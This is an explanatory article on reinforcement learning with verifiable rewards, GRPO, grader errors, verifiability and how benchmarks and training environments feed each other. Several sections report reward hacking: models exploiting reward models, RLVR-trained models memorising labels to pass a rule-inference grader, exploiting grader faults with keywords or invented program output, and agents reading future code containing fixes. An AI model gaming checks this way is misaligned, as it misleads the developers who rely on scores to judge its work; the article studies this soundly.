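# How automatically graded benchmarks and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards shape each other

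## How automatic grading works in tests and in training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure, called a grader, for scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models with one another, with earlier versions and sometimes with people. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems with known numerical answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. People can act as graders, but they are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an automatic grader, a short program that scores answers without human judgment.

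Developers also use these programs to train models. A model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt, and the mark serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### What the graders check

In mathematics, the usual grader is an answer matcher, which extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a stored one. Much of the difficulty is in extraction, so developers tell the model where to put the answer. For example, the reasoning model in DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is told to put it in a box at the end of the response. Better matchers also treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. A matcher checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound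 derivation.

For code, the grader runs the model's program against a set of unit tests. Each test gives the program an input and checks its output against the expected one. A typical grader gives credit only if every test passes.

Prose has no stored answer to compare against, but a program can still check whether it follows some instructions, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, has one checking function for each type of constraint, and takes the types from the work behind IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. DeepSeek-AI used an even simpler check, which rewarded the model for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right pairs of tags. These programs check only the constraint, so a dull or false reply passes a length check if it has the right length.

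For agents, which are models that operate software over many steps, the grading program instead inspects the final state of a simulated application. If the task is to cancel an order in a mock online shop, the program checks the shop's database afterwards to see whether the order is cancelled and every other record is unchanged. The steps the model took don't affect the score.

An automatic grader usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Many tasks cannot be graded this way, and whether a task can be has little to do with how important it is.

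### How a score becomes a reward

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same question in many different ways. RLVR exploits that variety. It normally starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and often one that has also imitated examples of good answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's manual, describes the cycle that follows, which in outline runs like this:

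1. The training program draws a batch of problems.
2. The model writes a group of separate attempts at each problem.
3. The grader marks every attempt.
4. The training program compares each mark with the average mark of the group.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters, so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and the tokens in below-average attempts less so.

The adjusted model then writes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats. Writing the attempts takes nearly all of the time, since marking them is usually quick.

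DeepSeek-AI reports one such run, which trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero without worked solutions written by people. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 problems with 16 attempts apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

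### One update, worked through

The comparison with the group average is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A mark means little without some idea of what to expect: a pass on a brutal problem is more informative than a pass on an easy one. The algorithm then in common use, proximal policy optimization (PPO), got its expectation from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself, that had to learn to predict rewards. GRPO drops the second network and uses the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

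*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 for each pass and −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. The advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation produces slightly smaller advantages. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a pass worth 10 points would produce the same advantages as a pass worth 1.

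The same arithmetic for other results shows how the emphasis shifts.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push upward, and a rare failure on an easy problem gets a strong push downward.

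In the standard form of the method, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If one of the two passing attempts contains a blunder that happened not to affect the final answer, the tokens in the blunder get +1.73 like all the others. The algorithm can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt, so it relies on many attempts, over which helpful steps should turn up more often in passes than in failures.

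Two mechanisms keep a single batch from changing the model too much. The first removes any further gain from changing a token's probability beyond a set limit, commonly about 20% in either direction, though DeepSeek-AI set a far looser limit for R1. With a 20% limit, if a token in a passing attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain. The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

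### When all the attempts agree

If all 8 attempts pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0), so the numerator of the formula and the standard deviation are both zero. Training software guards against the division by zero and sets the advantages to zero, which means the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Groups of attempts are often unanimous, meaning that all of them pass or all of them fail. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 8 attempts fail in about two-thirds of groups, but if it solves the problem half the time, less than 1% of groups are unanimous. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this calculation to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the group's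 standard deviation scales the update, so the scale is greatest when the attempts split evenly and falls to zero as they approach agreement.

The share of wasted groups also changes during training. As a model improves, more problems produce all-pass groups, while the hardest ones still produce all-fail groups. The system in *DAPO* (2025) discards all-pass and all-fail groups and samples more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. Without a measure like this, a run can look broken when it is not. Verma describes a run on hard competition mathematics in which 70% of steps showed zero reward. He had already written the order to stop it when he realized that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

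RLVR needs problems that a program can grade and that the current model solves some of the time. The supply of such problems shrinks as the model improves, which is one reason developers keep looking for new tasks with automatic graders.

### The contrast with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method, and its reward comes from people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score that accounts for those choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual assumption, which is that the probability of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

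P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win, and if response A scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of the time. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, it replaces the annotators in scoring new responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score higher.

The reward model's score is an estimate, which makes it a weak point in training. It may be accurate on average for the responses annotators saw, but training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest, including responses that no annotator compared and that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly wordy answers as typical results. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

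DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain the models. It did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness, where it had no program to grade responses, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage because longer exposure could lead to hacking. In experiments on GSM8K, *Tulu 3* likewise found that adding a reward model's scores to those from a grading program gave worse results than using the program's scores alone.

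Programs are still open to reward hacking. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) mentions instances of it during safety tests of an early reasoning model. A program's grade is less noisy than an estimate of human taste, but it also covers less. Liu and colleagues point out that a correctness checker doesn't measure tone, style or safety, and that passes may be so rare on hard tasks that the model has little to learn from. They regard the two methods as complementary, which seems right given that DeepSeek-AI used both on the same model.

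### From o1 to current practice

OpenAI's September 2024 post announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on that reasoning, and reported that performance kept rising with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not say what the reward was. OpenAI also wrote that GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, were saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the benchmarks to separate them. It therefore used AIME, on which o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

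Two months later, *Tulu 3* named RLVR and published a full recipe for it, crediting earlier projects that had trained on answer matching or the results of running code. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the smaller of the two main models went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger stayed at 93.5%, which left almost no room for improvement.

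RLVR and GRPO are separate ideas and were mostly used separately in 2024. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, while Tulu 3 used PPO with rewards computed by a program. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI combined GRPO with programmatic rewards at large scale in DeepSeek-R1 and released the resulting models for anyone to download.

By the end of that year Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review quoted by Willison (2025). In July 2026 Bay and Yearick described GRPO as the workhorse of training on verifiable reasoning. In Verma's manual, RLVR is an ordinary final stage, after imitation of good answers and tuning on preferences. The evidence is less direct for frontier models, the most capable at any given time. OpenAI has not disclosed its reward, so outsiders have to judge from open recipes and from people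 such as Karpathy who know the field from inside. On that evidence, RLVR is a standard part of how developers build reasoning models in 2026, though its share of the training at any particular company is much harder to establish.

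## What makes a task verifiable

The best-known account of which tasks suit RLVR is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei starts from the observation that checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers is close to symmetric, since the obvious way to check the sum is to repeat the addition. Checking can also be harder than proposing a solution, as in Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but would take years to test.

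From this asymmetry Wei derives what he calls the verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds a bolder prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- fast checking: a solution takes seconds to check
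- checking at scale: the grader can handle many solutions at once
- low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better

Grading must be fast and work at scale because training runs are so large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training included 5.3 million attempts, which would take one person about 44 years of full-time work to mark at one minute each.

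In November 2025, Karpathy gave a shorter list of conditions in a post that Willison quotes. The environment must be resettable, so the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. Efficiency and rewardability overlap with Wei's conditions, but Karpathy adds resettability, which concerns the task more than the grader. For example, it is easy to tell whether a negotiation ended in a deal, but nobody can rerun it from the same starting point, because the participants remember the last attempt.

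### The law as an argument

Wei supports his law with examples. Written out as an argument, it needs three premises:

1. If a program can check solutions to a task, developers can turn the task into a training environment.
2. Training in that environment makes the model pass the check more often.
3. A model that passes the check more often is better at the task.

Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create a training environment. That is mostly right for mathematics and software, where an attempt is text that a program can discard. In other domains, developers also need a way to reset the task and a large supply of problems. Wei himself thinks progress in the physical world has lagged behind progress in the digital world because iteration is slow.

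Training doesn't always raise the pass rate, even with a perfect grader. *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet* (Keles, 2025) gives the example of factoring a large number into primes. A program can check an answer by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the original number, which is fast, scalable and free of noise. But a failed check doesn't show how close the answer was, and a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to a GRPO update. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples gives a continuous reward, but that average is still zero if every attempt fails. Developers could start with small numbers, but no efficient method is known that would carry over to large ones.

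Wei could reply that his prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve. This protects the law but makes it harder to test. For most open problems, nobody knows in advance whether a solution is possible, so a failure to solve one doesn't count against the prediction.

Wei's historical evidence also has a gap. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets all of his conditions except continuous reward. If so, there are hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and we can't tell whether progress on those would have been slower. Practitioners still find the link between verifiability and progress convincing. In a later post, also quoted by Willison, Karpathy puts verifiable rewards first among his reasons for the recent strides in coding, and Wei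 expects the same mechanism to leave AI with uneven abilities.

The remaining premise, that passing more often means being better at the task, is most likely to hold when the grader measures exactly what people want. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. The score is the size of the outer hexagon, which is also the goal, and the solution doesn't have to work on any other problem. RLVR usually measures the goal less directly, because developers reward answers to problems whose solutions they already have and hope that the ability carries over to new ones.

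### Cheap, accurate and valid

Wei's low-noise condition combines accuracy and validity, but a grader can have one without the other, so it helps to separate three qualities of a grader. A grader is scalable if it can mark a huge number of attempts quickly and without people. It is accurate if it makes few mistakes about the property it checks, whether false passes (accepting an attempt that lacks the property) or false failures (rejecting one that has it). It is valid if a pass means that the model met the goal.

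*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies a task whose grader is fast and accurate but not valid. The model has to work out a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the grader checks only whether the model's output assigns the right label to each example. A model can therefore pass by listing each train with its direction, although such a list is useless for a train that isn't on it. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, took this shortcut, while GPT-4o and other models without such training did not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that one model took it on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Checking the labels more carefully would not have helped, but in training experiments the shortcut disappeared when the grader also required the answer to hold up on other versions of the puzzle with the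 same logical structure.

Even a proof checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program, called the kernel, can check every step of a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone first has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what the problem meant. If the problem is about integers but the translator writes natural numbers, the claim that every number is at least zero changes from false to trivially true.

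*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a subtler case, a Lean version of an entry in a reference work on mathematical functions. The Lean version passed a faithfulness check when it was translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review of the proof then found that two of the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof could be flawless and still establish nothing. The project now screens for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

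Automatic checks aren't always cheap, either. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) describe engineering design as a field where answers are checked by a solver, a program that computes whether a design works. They warn that solvers and answer parsers are often fragile and expensive at scale, even in well-structured fields.

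### How grading errors affect training

Graders are less accurate than the word "verifiable" suggests. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based answer matchers for mathematics are almost always right when they pass an answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the share falls to between 35% and 58%. Depending on their settings, four configurations of widely used matchers accepted from 54% to 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one but written differently. Language models used as graders tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On a set of 500 competition problems, one such grader passed 34% of wrong answers, while a rule-based matcher passed none.

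If the errors are random, a simple quantity predicts their effect. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. A correct attempt then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so what drives learning is the difference:

*J* = true-pass rate − false-pass rate = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds, in theory and in experiments on programming tasks, that noise mainly slows learning as long as *J* is above zero. When *J* is zero, correct and wrong attempts receive the same average reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. When *J* is below zero, wrong attempts receive more reward on average and performance collapses.

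Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a mild kind of noise on simple Python problems. They randomly chose whole groups of attempts, inverted every test result in them, and then scored the trained model with the correct tests. At error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89 that clean training reached, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. The uncertainty is wider than those differences, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points. Training tolerates this noise because most groups still push the model in the right direction. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so a pass that should get +1.73 gets −1.73. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the signal from another 20%, which leaves 60% on average. Errors scattered within groups did more damage, lowering the best score by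 roughly 3 to 5 points at a rate of only 10%, though each result comes from one or two runs.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier reports that models learn almost as well from answer keys that are entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked one of those keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those answers, training on the wrong key left accuracy 8% to 10% below training on a clean one, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. They also corrected a set of 600 database-query problems, 62% of which had errors, and found that training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

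Gupta and Joshi note that the two results are compatible because the errors differ. Plesner and colleagues used random errors, which averaged out. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's key were a model's own mistakes, so the reward kept reinforcing errors that the model already tended to make.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by adding specific faults to a perfect grader for sums of decimal numbers.

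| Fault in the grader | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Flips some marks at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Fails correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Passes answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stalls below the clean level |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the clean level |
| Passes anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

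A grader that wrongly fails a format does little lasting harm because the model learns to avoid that format, but a grader that wrongly passes something teaches the model to produce it. If the grader passes answers for containing "Certainly", the model can put the word in front of an ordinary calculation and still do the arithmetic, although training does little to improve it once nearly everything passes. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling a program, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean grader.

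A grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to how safe it is to use in training. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even where false passes were very rare at the start. It matters more whether the model can discover an error and reproduce it reliably. The evidence is still narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

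### Four test cases

Sudoku meets every criterion for a verifiable task. A program can check that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are unchanged. Any grid that passes this check is a solution.

A long factual essay is harder to verify. Most of its claims may be clearly true or false, but Wei notes that checking them all can take longer than writing the essay, so the task most obviously fails on speed and scale. Validity is also a problem, because an essay can be accurate throughout and still be badly argued or beside the point.

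The maintainability of a codebase is harder to verify than it looks. Code is maintainable if other people can understand it and change it later without breaking it, and that may take months to find out. Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly check. That check shows only whether the site works today. Unit tests also check only current behaviour, and they may have flaws even as tests of that.

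Scientific theories are the hardest case because experiments can take centuries to decide between them. Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could detect a shift because the stars are extremely far away, and this counted against the theory. Friedrich Bessel first measured stellar parallax successfully in 1838, almost 300 years after Copernicus had revived the theory. A grader that scored theories on predictive accuracy in 1543 would not have favoured Copernicus's, because its circular orbits predicted the planets' positions no better than the old Earth-centred system.

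A failed prediction doesn't settle whether a theory is wrong either. Astronomers inferred an unknown planet from Uranus's deviations from its predicted path, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They used the same reasoning to explain Mercury's deviations by a planet they named Vulcan, which does not exist. It was reasonable to keep looking for Vulcan until 1915, when Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

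This is consistent with Wei, who lists many scientific hypotheses among the things that are harder to check than to propose. It is evidence, though, against the idea that RLVR will work for science as a whole because science is verifiable. Some scientific tasks are verifiable, such as finding a better packing of hexagons or proving a stated theorem, but no one has a program that can judge which theory will prove fruitful.

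### Manufacturing verifiability

Verifiability also depends on how much work people have already put into a task. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to check a competition problem, and that a good set of test cases does the same for code. *Rethinking Verifiability* states that without the key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. The AIME is easy to grade because its authors solved the problems first. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, in Wei's example, a list of famous ones helps but leaves many answers to look up.

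Partial credit is another way to make a task more gradable. Plesner and colleagues rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, which can separate two attempts that both fail overall. Partial credit can also reveal progress that pass-or-fail grading would miss. One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing a published AI safety experiment, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as correct or incorrect, so the ability seemed to appear all at once, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

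The early attempts were so poor that a grader would have had almost nothing to reward, and the task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR. Some tasks may seem unverifiable today for the same reason. But this was a single task with three attempts per model, and the researcher could list the requirements because the experiment already existed. To give partial credit, someone has to know what a good result contains, and for a new theory nobody may know that yet.

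For tasks that are harder to verify, developers use rubrics (written lists of criteria) and language models as judges. But a rubric can list the wrong criteria, and Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a single colon as a response.

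## How one grader becomes both a test and a training reward

Making a task gradable takes work, and anyone who has done it for a test has also done most of the work of building a training environment. An environment is a task packaged with the files, tools or simulated software that a model acts on and the grader that scores the result. A benchmark with an automatic grader already has all of these parts. Coupling is the use of the same grader, or the same kind of grader, both to test models and to train them, and it tends to run in a loop:

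1. Researchers publish a benchmark with an automatic grader.
2. Developers build training tasks of the same kind.
3. Scores on the benchmark rise.
4. The benchmark saturates.
5. Researchers build a harder successor and give it an automatic grader too, so that results stay cheap and comparable.
6. Money and effort go to the domains with visible scores, which then get more tasks and more graders.

Open research projects document in detail how training tasks are built and how scores rise. But the claims that this training saturates benchmarks and that visible scores attract the money are mostly inference.

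### SWE-bench and its training sets

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. In each task, the model gets a snapshot of a Python project and an issue, which is a bug report or request filed on GitHub. The model edits the code, and the grader then runs two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else.

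*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on training software agents, calls SWE-bench's bundle of project, test commands and scoring scripts a "Gym Environment", a common name for the environments where reinforcement learning agents practice. But SWE-bench provided this bundle only for its test tasks. The 19,008 tasks in its public training split came with human solutions but no ready-to-run software, so a model could learn to imitate those solutions but couldn't have its own graded.

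Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on other projects, installed the software each task needed, and used SWE-bench's validation script to confirm that the human fix passed more tests than the original code. This took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks from 11 projects that are not in SWE-bench. They then collected 491 passing attempts by stronger models and trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate those attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

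The next step was to make tasks cheaper to produce. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) inserted bugs into working projects, using a language model for some and simple programs for others, and kept every bug that made a test fail. They produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time, and they too left out SWE-bench's projects. A model of the same size, trained on 5,016 successful attempts, reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 points. By February 2026, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) described a pipeline that started from a million proposed code changes and used AI agents to install the software, write missing tests and describe the problem. Its tasks closely follow SWE-bench's format, including both lists of tests.

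These results show that training on tasks in a benchmark's format can greatly raise a model's score on it, even when the training data contains none of the benchmark's items. They don't measure the effect of RLVR, because both teams used the grader to select passing attempts for their models to imitate, rather than to supply a reward.

A benchmark can also influence training when developers use it to choose training data. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of making bugs by training a small model on each kind and testing it on SWE-bench Verified. Undoing real historical changes gave the best result, 9.2%, which they had expected because those tasks are the most like SWE-bench. This is weak evidence that the resemblance itself helped, since two other methods reached 8.8% and 8.6%, and the uncertainty on each figure was nearly 2 points. Only the bugs that a language model had inserted on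 request did clearly worse, at 5.7%. Still, a team that chooses training tasks by their benchmark results moves its training toward the benchmark, even if it doesn't intend to.

### Saturation and successors

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from the research organization Epoch AI, the host says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, estimates that GPQA, a set of science questions written and reviewed by experts, lasted about two years.

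Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Their index measures how hard it is to tell the top five models apart:

*S* = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference.

The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%. On a test of 500 questions, *S* is 0.90, on the border of very high saturation. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same scores give 0.63, which is moderate. Akhtar and colleagues report that larger tests saturate less, but some of that follows from the formula. The index also doesn't require high scores, so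 a test on which the top five models tie at 30% counts as saturated.

Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the gaps between models narrow as developers repeatedly optimize against a fixed target, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of models, which would have improved even without this optimization.

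Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation. We would expect this if developers train on similar tasks and don't need leaked questions, but general improvement would produce the same pattern. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The joint analysis also had no variable for the kind of grader, so it can't show whether automatic grading speeds up saturation.

Successor benchmarks tend to stay in the same few domains. Burnham says that benchmarks have rarely covered anything outside mathematics, science and coding. Two of Epoch AI's newer ones fit this pattern. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour, without seeing the source code. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Burnham calls the requirements for these problems "somewhat unnatural",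 since each has to be unsolved, interesting and verifiable. Many important open problems meet the first two requirements, but a program can't check their solutions.

Benchmark developers usually prefer automatic grading, largely because it costs less. People still grade some prominent benchmarks, including GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of self-contained office tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs. A language model with detailed rubrics grades APEX-Agents, which covers law, consulting and banking. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, thinks human grading may become more practical as benchmarks move to fewer, larger tasks.

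### Four degrees of coupling

Training can resemble a test closely or loosely, and the meaning of a high score depends on which it is.

| What training shares with the test | Examples |
|---|---|
| The same items | Training on a benchmark's published test questions |
| The same templates, with new items | Public training splits of GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmarks APPS and MBPP |
| The same format and type of grader | SWE-Gym, SWE-smith |
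| Adjacent tasks only | Textbook questions for a science benchmark; spreadsheet exercises for a benchmark of office work |

A model that has trained on the test items may score well from memory. Akhtar and colleagues note that this trivially inflates scores, and they cite OpenAI's conclusion that results on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark's projects during training. Nothing technical prevents training on the test items, because a published benchmark contains everything needed to do it.

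Training splits are a long-established and open form of coupling, in which a benchmark's creators write one pool of problems and set some aside for training. Among programming benchmarks, APPS assigns half of its 10,000 problems to training and MBPP assigns 374 of its 974, while HumanEval assigns none of its 164. Pan and colleagues mention GSM8K and MATH as sets that researchers use for both training and testing. *Tulu 3* used RLVR to reward answers to GSM8K's training problems and reported scores on its test problems. Such scores are a fair measure of whether a model has learned to solve that kind of problem, but a weaker measure of how it would do on word problems that someone else wrote.

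When training tasks share a benchmark's format, the model practises the same routine on different content. A model trained on SWE-smith has never seen the projects in SWE-bench, but it has practised reading an issue, finding the fault, editing the code and passing the tests. There is no sharp boundary between sharing a format and sharing templates. SWE-Gym is closer to the benchmark than SWE-smith is, because Pan and colleagues used SWE-bench's own scripts on real issues, while most of the bugs in SWE-smith are artificial.

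Adjacency is the hardest degree to define, since any two tasks have something in common. It can also arise by accident. Burnham points out that if models improve on a benchmark its creators keep hidden, the reason may be that a laboratory happened to buy a very similar environment.

### What laboratories buy

Barber and Denain give the fullest account of how developers obtain environments, in interviews with 18 people published through Epoch AI in January 2026. The interviewees worked at companies that sell environments, frontier laboratories and "neolabs" (newer model developers such as Cursor). Half spoke to the interviewers and half replied in writing.

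They described three uses of an environment: training a model with reinforcement learning, benchmarking a model, and collecting successful attempts for another model to imitate, as Pan and colleagues did. Most use is for reinforcement learning. An employee of one vendor estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by "perhaps 10-20x". This is one person's impression of one company's orders, and customers can change how they use an environment after delivery. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers used an environment for reinforcement learning and how much for collecting examples.

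Vendors may price the simulated software and the tasks separately, since one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain report these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 for complex software tasks |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
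| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | About 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Much of what laboratories pay for is evidently quality control rather than quantity, since a task in SWE-smith cost less than 3 cents. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important requirement, and one described models that looked up the solution or read later versions of the project that already contained the fix. The pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* deletes those later versions before the model starts. Poor tasks are also expensive to use. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy.

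Customers also specify difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. This fits GRPO, which needs groups that contain both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 2.5%, a group of 8 attempts has an 18% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has an 80% chance. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model can't yet solve, because they may become learnable later, and discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, 94% of groups of 8 would still have mixed results, so the reason for discarding it is presumably that harder tasks make better use of the computing budget.

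A good test needs tasks of much the same difficulty as training does, because a task that every model fails or every model passes can't show which models are better. A new benchmark on which the best models score a few percent is therefore close to the ideal difficulty for training, and once models saturate it, its tasks are useless for both purposes. Making benchmarks and making training tasks also require overlapping skills. One interviewee thought the best makers of training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

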